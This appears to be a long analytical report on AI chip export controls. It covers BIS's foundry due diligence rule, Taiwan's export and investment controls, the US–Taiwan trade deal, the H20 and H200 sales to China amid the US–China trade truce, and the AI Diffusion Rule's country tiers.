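SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to ship Ascend chips in 2025 at a rate that would use about 1.46 million dies a year. At that rate, the TSMC dies would last between 16 months and two years. Huawei also had access to roughly enough Korean memory for these dies. Each die needs about four stacks of HBM, so 2.9 million dies would need 11.6 million stacks, and SemiAnalysis estimated that China had stockpiled 13 million.

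The order was small for TSMC. SemiAnalysis valued the wafers at about $500 million, while TSMC's revenue in 2024 alone was about $90 billion. A control that depends on one very large foundry is difficult because a share of output too small to affect TSMC's financial results can supply China's leading AI chip designer for a year or more.

In November 2024, Reuters reported that the United States had ordered TSMC to stop shipping advanced AI chips to Chinese customers. BIS added Sophgo and 15 other organisations to the Entity List in January 2025. In April, Reuters reported that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more, since US law allows fines of up to twice the value of the transactions. TSMC's liability depends partly on what it knew, or should have known, about where the dies were going.

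### The foundry due diligence rule

BIS responded to such cases by changing what foundries must assume about their customers. Since October 2023, it had told foundries to investigate any order for a chip with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) concluded that this was too weak, because some chips with fewer transistors were powerful enough to need a licence and foundries often had no good way to check customers' claims about performance.

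Under the new rule, which foundries had to follow from 31 January 2025, BIS presumes that any logic chip a foundry makes at 16 or 14 nanometres or below is a controlled AI chip for data centres. The presumption also applies to the companies that package the chips. Foundries and packaging companies need a licence unless they overcome the presumption, which they can do in one of three ways.

The easiest way is to have a trusted designer. BIS published a list of 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, Apple and the Taiwanese companies MediaTek and Realtek. Other designers can count as "authorized" if they are headquartered in Taiwan or certain partner countries, have no Chinese parent and give the foundry information about themselves and their chips. The foundry sends this information to BIS every quarter. The rule then relies on the designer to classify the chip honestly, so an approved designer's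 AI chips still need any licence that their performance and destination require.

For other designers, the foundry can package the chip itself and confirm that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. One of 24 approved packaging companies can confirm this instead, according to 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*. The H200 has 80 billion transistors, and Apple's main iPhone processor of 2023 had 19 billion. Transistor count is a rough guide to performance, but BIS chose it because the foundry and packager can verify it. The foundry also knows which process it used.

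BIS justified its trust in companies from Taiwan and the partner countries by saying that these places belong to international export control agreements, can control important items, or "otherwise have incentive to ensure compliance". Taiwan's diplomatic isolation keeps it out of Wassenaar and the other main agreements, so it must have qualified on one of the other two grounds. A month earlier, BIS had left Taiwan, like South Korea, off the list of countries exempt from its new equipment rule. BIS seems to have trusted Taiwanese chip designers more than Taiwan's controls on equipment.

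The foundry rule was weakened early because its worldwide reach depended on licence requirements in the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS said in May 2025 it would not enforce. By August 2026, a member of the House of Representatives was publicly asking the government to enforce the foundry rule, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*.

BIS also gave smaller designers more time to apply for full approval. Those that had not applied were supposed to lose their authorized status from April 2026, but BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved that date to 31 December 2026. A designer that applies on the last day can keep its status for another 180 days, until late June 2027. BIS said it needed the time to process applications, which suggests that vetting is slow.

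### The narrowing of November 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) tightened the presumption and added licence requirements for AI chips going to five countries and for data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Since 19 November, designers can no longer use the transistor count to overcome the presumption if they or their parent company are located in China or another country of concern, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. These designers can use only the first route, approved or authorized status. 이 writes that the purpose is to stop Chinese companies from obtaining chips through businesses in third countries.

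Under the January 2025 rule, BIS does not approve chip designers headquartered in China. If that still holds, TSMC now needs a US licence to make any logic chip at 16 nanometres or below that a Chinese company has designed, including an ordinary phone processor. This would extend the control well beyond AI and give Chinese designers a strong reason to move their orders to SMIC, whose capacity at these sizes is already in demand for AI chips.

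Honest small chip designers in the five other countries will bear some of the burden because, according to 이, they were the main users of the transistor routes. Taiwanese designers can still use all three routes. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, so details may change. Morrison Foerster notes that although BIS formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, it kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. US jurisdiction over TSMC's AI chips therefore doesn't depend on where TSMC sends them.

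### Taiwan's own controls

Taiwan requires licenses to export what its law calls strategic high-tech commodities. Its main list of these copies the European Union's list of goods with both civilian and military uses. China is a "restricted region" under Taiwanese law, but only for 12 categories of chipmaking equipment. Even so, CSIS described Taiwan in March 2025 as a partial exception among US partners, because the others had no advanced chip technology controls aimed specifically at China.

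Taiwan's export controls have gaps similar to Japan's. They cover unlisted goods only where there is a risk of weapons of mass destruction, and they do not cover services. In August 2024 DSET, a research institute funded by the Taiwanese government, reported that the Chinese company Bitmain had designed and built controlled AI chips with the help of TSMC's factories, the Taiwanese packaging company ASE and engineers working from Taiwan.

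On 10 June 2025, Taiwan added Huawei, SMIC and some of their subsidiaries to its own entity list (Nusca, *Taiwan moves to restrict China tech*, 2025). They were among 601 additions, which brought the total to 10,844 (WorldECR, *Taiwan adds China's Huawei and SMIC to its export control list*, 2025). Taiwanese companies now need a permit to send controlled goods to either company. Three months before the listing, CSIS had written that no US ally had publicly placed such controls on Chinese AI and chip companies.

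The listing changed little for TSMC, which US rules already prevented from serving Huawei, but it mattered more for companies that build and supply chip factories. Bloomberg had reported in 2023 that several Taiwanese companies were helping to build chip plants linked to Huawei. aggregoctt's *Taiwan places export controls on Huawei and SMIC* says Bloomberg expected Huawei and SMIC to lose access to Taiwanese construction technology, materials and equipment after the listing. That may overstate the effect, since the listing requires permits rather than banning exports, and Taiwan has not published how many permits it grants.

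The listing also lets Taiwanese customs officers inspect and stop shipments under their own law, which BIS can't do in Taiwan. But an entity list applies only to the companies it names. It would not have stopped the Sophgo orders, because TSMC's customer was Sophgo.

### Keeping the newest processes at home

Since 2002, twenty years before the US controls, Taiwan has limited what its chipmakers may build in China. The economics ministry reviews each investment and has required plants in China to use older technology than plants in Taiwan. TSMC's factory in Nanjing, for example, makes chips at 16 nanometres and above.

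Taiwan's limits on overseas chip plants now apply outside China too. In 2025 the legislature gave the government more power to block overseas investments in sensitive technology. Late that year, officials described an "N−2" rule, under which overseas plants, including those in the United States, must stay two generations behind TSMC's best process in Taiwan.

Taiwan's best-known prosecutions are also more about protecting its technology than about shipments of finished goods. In 2017 prosecutors charged a former TSMC engineer with passing information to a Shanghai chipmaker. Amendments to the National Security Act announced in 2022 created a list of core technologies, including manufacturing processes at 14 nanometres and below, and set heavier penalties for stealing them. People who work on these technologies must undergo a review before travelling to China.

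In March 2025, Taiwanese investigators said they were looking into 11 Chinese companies, including SMIC, suspected of illegally recruiting Taiwanese engineers. That August, prosecutors charged three people with taking secrets of TSMC's 2-nanometre process. One had left TSMC for the Taiwanese branch of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese supplier to TSMC. Taiwan clearly wants to protect TSMC's lead, even from companies in friendly countries. This helps US export controls when the technology would otherwise go to China, but it conflicts with the American wish to have the newest factories in the United States.

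### The trade deal of 2026

Taiwan and the United States signed an investment memorandum on 15 January 2026 and a broader trade agreement on 12 February. In the memorandum, Taiwanese companies committed to invest $250 billion in chips, energy and AI in the United States, and Taiwan offered credit guarantees to support up to $250 billion more. In return, the United States agreed to cap its "reciprocal" tariff on most Taiwanese goods at 15 per cent.

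The memorandum ties tariff relief for chips to the construction of US plants. A company building a US plant could import up to 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity without paying any new chip duty (Diamond, 2026, *U.S. and Taiwan sign agreement on trade investment*). Once the plant is finished, the quota falls to 1.5 times its capacity. For a plant that can make a million chips a year, the quota would fall from 2.5 million to 1.5 million. To get back to 2.5 million, the company would have to start building another plant with a capacity of 400,000.

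The United States also promised Taiwan preferential chip tariff treatment that would take into account Taiwan's "economic and national security alignment", according to USTR's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*. This gives Taiwan a reason not to loosen its controls on China. But the fact sheet contains no specific promise about chip export controls, and Taiwan had listed Huawei and SMIC seven months before the memorandum. As in Japan and South Korea, there is little evidence that the deal produced new controls.

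Months later, in May, the trade agreement had still not entered into force, and the United States had not imposed the new tariffs on Taiwanese chips (NTD's *US Cuts Tariffs on Select Taiwan Goods, but Chip Question Remains Open* (2026)). Cheng Li-chiun, Taiwan's vice premier, wanted each company's quota agreed before any chip tariff began, and said in June that until then, the later the tariff came, the better (CNA's *鄭麗君：美232半導體關稅定案前 擬先確認台廠優惠待遇* (2026)).

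The tariff cap also became less certain. The Supreme Court ruled in 2026 that the emergency law behind the reciprocal tariffs did not authorise them. In July the United States used a different law to impose a 10 per cent tariff on some Taiwanese goods, and the final rate will depend on an inquiry into excess manufacturing capacity (Focus Taiwan, *Taiwan's Section 301 tariff rate not final*, 2026). In September Lutnick said a broad chip tariff was coming, with exemptions for companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States (Law360, *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*). He also expected Taiwan to announce another 20 to 30 billion dollars of investment (Taipei Times, *Taiwan to announce at least US$20bn in US chip investments*, 2026). Washington has considerable leverage because these terms are not yet final.

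Factories in Arizona could eventually make the controls easier to enforce, because US officials can inspect records and prosecute on their own territory, but they don't yet replace Taiwan. When Nvidia and TSMC presented the first Arizona-made wafer for Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips in October 2025, the dies still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. Lutnick said in January 2026 that he wanted to bring 40 per cent of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States, which Cheng called impossible.

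### Does Taiwan align because it needs American protection?

A common explanation for Taiwan's cooperation is that it doesn't want to antagonize the United States, which might defend it against China. China claims the island and has not ruled out force. Taiwan buys most of its weapons from the United States, but no US treaty guarantees its defence, so Taiwanese leaders have good reason to worry about losing American goodwill.

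This explanation fits the general direction of Taiwan's policy but not its timing. Taiwan needed American protection just as much in 2020, yet it waited five years to put Huawei on its own list. South Korea also relies on the United States for its defence but still has no chip controls like those of Japan and the Netherlands.

By June 2025, TSMC faced a possible billion-dollar fine over the Sophgo affair, and President Trump had threatened Taiwan with a 32 per cent tariff. Both were American pressure, but they concerned trade and law more than defence. They came so close together that nobody outside the Taiwanese government can say which mattered more. Taiwan's trade administration itself cited arms proliferation and national security as its reasons.

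Those reasons are believable. Taiwan would be the most likely target of a stronger Chinese military, and it began restricting chip investment in China long before the United States asked for anything similar. It has also used export controls for purposes unrelated to the United States. In September 2025, it announced limits on chip exports to South Africa in a dispute over the status of its office there, then suspended them within days.

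Aligning with US export controls has also harmed Taiwan less than it might harm South Korea. TSMC quickly replaced Huawei's orders, and the share of Taiwan's exports going to mainland China and Hong Kong fell from about 44 per cent in 2020 to less than a third in 2024. In July 2025, China banned exports of goods with military uses to eight Taiwanese organisations, but these were mainly in defence and aerospace. Retaliating against Taiwan's chip industry would be awkward for China because it still buys many Taiwanese chips that are not export-controlled.

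The explanation that Taiwan gives the United States what it wants in return for protection is weakest for the newest factories. It implies that Taiwan would let TSMC take its best processes to Arizona, but many Taiwanese see those processes as part of their protection. Tsai Ing-wen, then president, called the industry a "silicon shield" in 2021. TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, was more cautious the next year, saying that because the company supplies so much of the world, "maybe somebody will refrain from attacking". Anyone who believes that the industry helps deter an attack has a security reason to resist American requests to move production.

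TSMC's reliance on American machines explains the 2020 cutoff better than any decision by the Taiwanese government. Taipei did not object, probably partly because it feared losing American protection. It would be easier to judge how much Taiwan's controls depend on Washington if the United States relaxed its own. BIS relaxed them slightly in January 2026, when it opened the way for H200 sales to China on condition that the extra production did not take foundry capacity from American customers.

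## The US–China trade truce and sales of Nvidia chips to China

Since 2025 the United States has changed its AI chip controls several times while negotiating with China over trade. It banned sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, allowed them again in July, and in December agreed to allow sales of the much more powerful H200. China used its control over minerals as leverage in those negotiations, and has also kept out most of the H200s that reached Hong Kong under the new policy.

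### The H20 ban and its reversal

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the United States tightened its rules in October 2023. The main threshold in those rules is a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, but they also restrict many chips above 2,400. The H20 has a TPP of about 2,370.

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China, because the chip might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and orders it could no longer use.

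The ban came during a tariff fight. Trump had announced tariffs on most of the world on 2 April, and two days later China began to require licences for exports of seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Within two months, some carmakers had to stop production lines. The two governments cut their tariffs in May, then quarrelled over how slowly China was licensing magnets. In late May the United States stopped American companies from selling chip-design software to China. It lifted that restriction in early July, after China promised to issue licences faster.

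The United States reversed its ban on selling the H20 to China two weeks later. In *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, Becher credits intense lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, who had met officials in both Washington and Beijing. But Commerce Secretary Lutnick tied the reversal to the deal on magnets, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 a negotiating chip that the United States had used in the trade talks.

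In August, Trump announced that Nvidia and its rival AMD would pay the government 15 per cent of their revenue from these sales. He said he had asked for 20 per cent and Huang negotiated it down to 15. The legal basis was doubtful, since the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the government did not publish a rule to put the arrangement into effect.

Nvidia soon had very little H20 revenue to share. Chinese regulators summoned the company on 31 July over alleged security flaws in the chip, which Nvidia denied, and then urged Chinese companies not to buy it. Nvidia sold about 50 million dollars' worth of H20s in the quarter to October 2025, and a 15 per cent share of that would be 7.5 million dollars. In the quarter when the ban began, it had sold 4.6 billion dollars' worth before the licence requirement stopped shipments.

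### How the H20 and H200 compare

| | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers | 148 | 989 |
| TPP | 148 × 16 ≈ 2,370 | 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 |
| Memory | 96 gigabytes | 141 gigabytes |
| Memory bandwidth | 4,000 gigabytes per second | 4,800 gigabytes per second |
| Payment to the US government | 15% of revenue (announced) | 25% tariff |

By TPP the H200 is 6.7 times as powerful. The gap is much smaller when a chip runs a language model for a single user, because memory bandwidth then limits its speed. With a model of 70 billion one-byte parameters, the H20 can write at most

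4,000 ÷ 70 ≈ 57 tokens a second,

compared with 69 for the H200. Training is different, because the processor does far more calculation for each byte it reads, and there the H200's advantage comes closer to the full 6.7. The H20 was therefore a useful chip for running models, and the H200 gives Chinese companies much more help in training them.

### The affiliates rule and rare earths

A company on the Entity List could often keep buying American goods through a subsidiary with a different name. BIS's affiliates rule of late September 2025 closed that route by extending the restrictions to any company at least 50 per cent owned by one or more listed companies, such as one owned 30 per cent by one listed company and 25 per cent by another. The rule covered thousands of companies that were not on any published list, so exporters had to trace their customers' ownership.

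China answered on 9 October by greatly extending its own controls. It added five more rare earths, and AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) also mentions industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology. The most ambitious rule would have required a Chinese licence for goods made outside China if listed Chinese rare earths made up 0.1 per cent or more of their value. The equivalent US threshold is 25 per cent for most goods going to China. China also planned to review exports for advanced chip production case by case, which could have given it influence over chipmaking in Taiwan and South Korea.

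Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff. He and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October and agreed to a truce. The United States suspended the affiliates rule for a year from 10 November 2025, and China paused its October controls for the same period. China also suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It had imposed that ban in December 2024, the day after BIS announced its controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM). China's licensing of the first seven rare earths stayed in force.

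This is the clearest case of Chinese pressure removing a US control, because each side openly suspended its measures in exchange for the other doing the same. In one sense neither gained much, since the measures were less than two months old and dropping them returned both sides roughly to where they had been in early September. But China had learned that threatening mineral supplies could get a US rule suspended in about a month.

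### The approval of the H200

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, and said Xi had responded positively. He had earlier considered allowing a chip from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, according to *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips*. BIS put the decision into its regulations in January, as it announced in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). The new policy also covers AMD's MI325X.

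One condition is that China may receive no more than half the volume of a chip that US customers have bought. *Regulations and implications* cites an estimate that Nvidia had sold about 2 million H200s in the United States, which would allow about 1 million for China. Exporters must also certify that the sales will not cause a US shortage. Bloomberg's *Memory Shortage to Hit Nvidia China Approvals, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) reports that Moolenaar, the chair of the House China committee, argued that scarce memory would make this requirement hard to meet and so limit the number of licences.

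The US government has a stronger legal basis for its 25 per cent charge than it had for the 15 per cent charge. Nvidia brings the chips from Taiwan to the United States before sending them on to China. The government charges a tariff when the chips enter the United States, so it is formally taxing imports rather than exports.

### How many chips China received

In February an export enforcement official told Congress that Nvidia had still sold no H200s to China (Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026)), and Lutnick said the same in April. He said Beijing was blocking purchases to steer companies' spending towards Chinese chipmakers. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Secretary says Nvidia still hasn't sold any H200 AI GPUs* (2026) says BIS was also slow because its head, Jeffrey Kessler, was reportedly reviewing every application himself.

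Commerce had cleared around ten Chinese companies by May, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters on 14 July that a unit of the telecoms company ZTE and two other firms had since received approval. Kessler told Congress that day that exports had been "minimal". The number of chips licensed is not public. The Office of Senator Coons (2026) published a letter in May asking Lutnick for it. The number of chips Chinese firms had bought was still undisclosed in July, according to FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026). No one has published how many applications BIS refused.

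In August, ByteDance and Tencent took the first sizeable deliveries. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reports that most licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which doesn't have the electricity to run them. Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong by early November while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports (AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026)). At 700 watts each, the processors alone would need 420 megawatts. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so under those rules the chips had already been exported to China.

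Nvidia stopped shipping US-approved AI chips to China in November. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), another Reuters report, quotes Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, as saying that the company sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October and had no plans to sell more. She gave no reason. Several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s.

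These figures are hard to reconcile. If the $2.4 billion had paid for all 600,000 chips, each would have cost $4,000, a small fraction of the normal price. At an assumed price of $25,000 to $30,000 per chip, the sales come to 80,000 to 96,000 chips, which is more consistent with several companies holding 10,000 each. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of the Hong Kong stock as sales, or the figure of 600,000 is too high.

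If it is right, China's import limits have held back a great deal of computing power. Huawei's Ascend 910C has a TPP of about 12,500, so 600,000 H200s equal

600,000 × 15,800 ÷ 12,500 ≈ 760,000

of them. SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to ship 653,000 in the whole of 2025.

FDD, a Washington think tank that wants tighter controls, argues that even limited sales are already a serious risk. DeepSeek reported that the main training of its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which calculate about as fast as H200s. A company with 10,000 H200s could repeat that in about 12 days. Leading models now need far more computing power than V3 did, so this doesn't show that 10,000 chips are enough to compete at the frontier.

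### The meetings of 2026 and the extensions

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. At the September meeting, they agreed to set up a channel on AI safety while trade talks continued (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). None of the meetings produced a lasting trade deal, so both governments had to extend their suspensions in November.

| Measure | Imposed by | Suspended until |
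|---|---|---|
| Affiliates rule | United States | 10 January 2027 |
| Rare earth and other controls of October 2025 | China | 10 January 2027 |
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States | China | 27 January 2027 |

The US extension is in BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026), and China matched it on 9 November. China extended the third suspension on 24 November, according to The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026). That article gives the end date as 27 January in one place and, probably by mistake, as "through 2027" in another. International Business Times' *China Gives US Chipmakers Two-Month Lifeline* (2026) supports the January date.

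The first suspensions lasted a year, but these last two months. Shorter terms let each side threaten to end the truce more often. They also make it hard for companies to base their plans on the rules.

### Why Washington tightened controls in the week of a summit

On 16 November, two days before Trump landed in Shenzhen to meet Xi, BIS issued its new rule on shipments to Southeast Asia and Brazil and on rented computing power. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day of their talks.

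Caputo and Curi (2026) report in Axios, citing six unnamed sources, that Trump approved action against companies suspected of diverting Nvidia chips in May, in August and again on 5 November, and that Lutnick held it up each time. At the November meeting, Lutnick warned that the action would "start a trade war with China", and other officials replied that China was already doing what he feared. The timing shows how mixed US policy was, since BIS filed its extension of the truce at 4:15 that afternoon and the group went to the Oval Office at about five.

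By then Nvidia was in the middle of a scandal over Huang's relationship with an employee of Megaspeed, a customer suspected of diverting chips. US intelligence believed the employee was a Chinese agent. Huang resigned the following week. Dille's *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (2026) calls the new rule the first policy response to the scandal. Lutnick's department issued the rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, as BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) points out in its first sentence.

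Congress also put pressure on the administration. The Democrats had just won the midterm elections and were signalling that they would push for strict chip controls, which gave the administration a reason to act before the new Congress began asking questions in January.

The rule was also easier for China to tolerate than some alternatives, because it left the affiliates rule suspended and the H200 policy in place. China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) reports that Trump appeared to treat limits on the most advanced chips as separate from sales of older ones. Bessent, who had led the trade talks with China, was among those who wanted the controls, so he presumably judged that China would not abandon the truce over them.

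So far that judgement has held up. On 17 November China's foreign ministry accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security and promised to take any necessary countermeasures (*China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026)). The commerce ministry made a similar threat. But Xi still met Trump at the airport, which Chinese leaders very rarely do, and a week after the threats China extended the mineral suspension.

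Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told China Money Network that Beijing saw Trump as its "best option" and blamed the new controls on divisions among his officials. If so, retaliation would have weakened the one person who might reverse the controls. The News International reports that Trump has since moved to get Huang reinstated at Nvidia. China's restraint could also be temporary, since its suspensions expire in January, when it can decide whether to retaliate.

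### Were the controls bargaining chips?

Washington may have come to treat export controls as something to trade. The clearest examples are the software ban and the affiliates rule, which the United States dropped as part of deals over minerals. Bessent said the H20 controls had been used in much the same way.

The lack of new additions to the Entity List is also evidence. As of 11 November, Commerce had added no company for more than a year, according to *Scoop*, a second Axios report (Curi and Caputo 2026). Its sources say that Lutnick resisted listing Megaspeed because he feared escalation with China. Commerce denies that Bessent confronted him about it. A freeze like this is easy to overlook because it isn't announced in a rule, but it may have weakened the controls more than the H20 reversal did, since Chinese companies can keep setting up new buyers that aren't on the list.

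The H200 approval fits less well, because neither government announced a Chinese concession in return and China then blocked most of the imports. Trump may have meant the approval as a gesture to protect the truce. Forkast interprets the continued licensing similarly, as leverage and political signalling more than commerce. If so, he offered something the Chinese government only partly wanted. In the 2025 talks, China asked for looser export controls on HBM, which would have helped it make its own chips.

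### Do sales keep China dependent?

The other reading is that selling China good chips, but not the best ones, keeps its developers on American technology. Huang made this argument for years. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) quotes him as saying in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market is "a disservice to our country". Lutnick argued in July 2025 that the United States should sell China enough for its developers to become addicted to American technology.

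This argument has some merit. Most AI software runs on CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and moving to Huawei's chips takes a lot of engineering work. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei chips, failed and gone back to Nvidia. The Chinese government's behaviour also supports the argument. It has accepted a shortage of computing power to protect domestic chipmakers, which makes little sense unless it thinks imports would hold them back.

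The crux is how far imported chips replace Chinese ones. Suppose China imports computing power M, and Chinese companies make cM less as a result. China's total then rises by

M(1 − c).

Nvidia's sales weaken Huawei and do the United States little harm if c is close to 1, but they simply give China more computing power if c is close to 0. In 2026 c is probably near 0, because the supply of memory limits Huawei's output, and Huawei could sell every chip it makes even with competition from Nvidia. Over several years c could be higher, since lower expected sales would discourage investment in new factories. But the Chinese government can pay for those factories itself and has been doing so.

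US policy has also been too erratic to make China depend much on American chips. In twenty months the United States banned the H20, allowed it and approved the H200, and then Nvidia stopped shipping. A Chinese company that planned around American chips would have had to change its plans several times. If dependence was the goal, the April 2025 ban did lasting damage, because it gave Chinese officials a strong argument for telling companies to buy Chinese chips.

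### Lobbying and revenue

Revenue is the weakest of the proposed causes. The 15 per cent share was announced a month after the H20 reversal, so it can't easily explain that decision. The 25 per cent tariff would have raised at most 600 million dollars on the latest quarter's sales, which is very little for the US government. The payments were probably more useful for defending the sales to critics at home.

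By 2026, Nvidia's licensed sales to China were small, at about 2 per cent of the 115.8 billion dollars in revenue it reported for the quarter. But Nvidia had hoped to sell much more there, and Huang's lobbying reflected the size of the market the company might lose for good.

The effects of lobbying and trade bargaining are hard to separate because both favored allowing chip sales. Lobbying alone did not prevent the H20 ban in April 2025. NPR reported that the White House had dropped its plan for the ban after Huang attended a dinner at Trump's Florida club, but the ban went ahead. It ended only after a deal on magnets, so bargaining looks like the more important cause of the reversal.

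The reverse is probably true for the H200. Huang lobbied for months, and China made no visible concession. Caputo and Curi write that Huang largely persuaded Trump and Lutnick that sales were good for national security. Nvidia also seems to have influenced enforcement. Curi and Caputo cite a *New York Times* report that Kessler abruptly stopped an investigation into Megaspeed after Nvidia intervened. CBS News' *Lutnick should have prevented the diversion of sensitive Nvidia AI chips* describes critics' questions about Lutnick's friendship with Huang.

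Controls tightened in November 2026, even though the truce was still in force and a summit was days away. If fear of China had been the main restraint, they should have stayed as they were. But the standing of Nvidia and of Lutnick had changed, which suggests that their influence had been holding controls back at least as much as the truce had. This evidence is only rough, because the scandal and the election also made inaction riskier for Trump.

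### What loosening means for allies

The H200 approval put governments that restrict their own companies in an awkward position, most clearly South Korea's. Samsung and SK Hynix face a presumption of denial on sales of HBM to Chinese chip designers. Each H200 contains six stacks of HBM, but BIS reviews H200 sales to China case by case. Korean memory can therefore go to China inside an American product but generally not on its own. If the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong exist, they contain 3.6 million stacks, more than the 2 million that SemiAnalysis expected China's CXMT to make in 2026.

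The US government can reasonably answer that selling chips while withholding the machines that make them is a consistent policy. The argument for keeping China dependent on US chips requires equipment controls, because China has to buy chips only if it can't produce enough of its own. An ally that accepts this still has cause to complain, because ASML and Tokyo Electron give up sales so that China will have to buy from Nvidia, and the US government collects the tariff on those chips.

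There is little sign so far that looser US controls have led other countries to loosen theirs. The Netherlands and Japan kept their licence requirements through every reversal described here. The reversals are more likely to make allies refuse to add new controls. A minister who is asked to restrict another product has to tell parliament that security requires it, and Washington might then trade away its own version of the control a few months later.

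The truce also protects allies less than it protects the United States, because China can maintain it while putting pressure on Japan. China's suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports applies to American buyers, and The News International notes that it is unclear whether Japan will get similar relief on rare earths.

Tighter controls also cause problems for companies in allied countries. The News International reports that the November rule led South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers to halt certain shipments to Chinese buyers. The affiliates rule, which helped set off the Nexperia dispute, could cause more trouble. If the two governments let their suspensions lapse on 10 January, the rule will again apply to companies in Europe and Asia whose governments have no part in the talks.

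## The AI Diffusion Rule and chip deals with the Gulf states

American AI chips sold to third countries can still serve Chinese companies, through diversion or remote access. A week before leaving office in January 2025, the Biden administration tried to reduce this risk by limiting how much AI computing power most of the world could buy. The Trump administration dropped the limits four months later, before companies had to comply, and began negotiating with large buyers individually. The first big agreements were with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, which make no AI chips but have the money and energy for very large data centres.

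### Three groups of countries

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, sorted the world into three groups. Companies could send unlimited numbers of AI chips to 18 close partners: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. Exports to China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo still faced a presumption of denial. The rest of the world formed a middle group.

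The top group included all the main chip-producing partners, even South Korea, which had not adopted chip controls of its own.

Each country in the middle group could import chips with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 790 million between 2025 and 2027. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025), the cap was the same "from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia". Nvidia's H100, which calculates as fast as the H200 but has less memory, has a TPP of about 15,800, so the cap came to

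790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 chips.

BIS would presume approval of licences until a country reached its cap, and then refuse them.

There were several ways to get more chips than the cap allowed. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips needed no licence and didn't count towards the cap. A government could double its country's cap by signing an agreement to align its export controls and technology security with those of the United States, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A company from the middle group could also apply to become a "national validated end user", with its own allowance.

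These limits were tighter than they look, because each newer chip uses up more of the allowance. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* converted some of the limits into numbers of GB300s, chips from Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

| Route | Limit in H100s | Same computing power in GB300s |
|---|---|---|
| Small order | 1,700 | about 450 |
| Country cap, 2025–2027 | 50,000 | about 13,200 |
| Country cap with a government agreement | 100,000 | about 26,400 |
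| Validated company, by the end of 2027 | 320,000 | about 84,400 |

Validated companies had to meet strict security conditions. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) lists checks on ownership, staff and suppliers, and the US government's standard for protecting its most sensitive unclassified cloud data. CSIS adds that applicants from the middle group would face close scrutiny of their efforts to stop depending on Chinese suppliers, and that ending this dependence would be expensive for the many that had built their networks with cheap Chinese equipment.

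Companies from the United States and its close partners could apply for a single authorisation to build data centres nearly anywhere. BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025) explains that they had to keep at least 75 per cent of their controlled chips in these countries and could put no more than 7 per cent in any one other country. American companies also had to keep half of their chips in the United States. The rule was meant to keep the training of the most advanced models in the United States and allied countries. It also restricted exports of the weights (learned parameters) of the most powerful closed models.

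### Who objected

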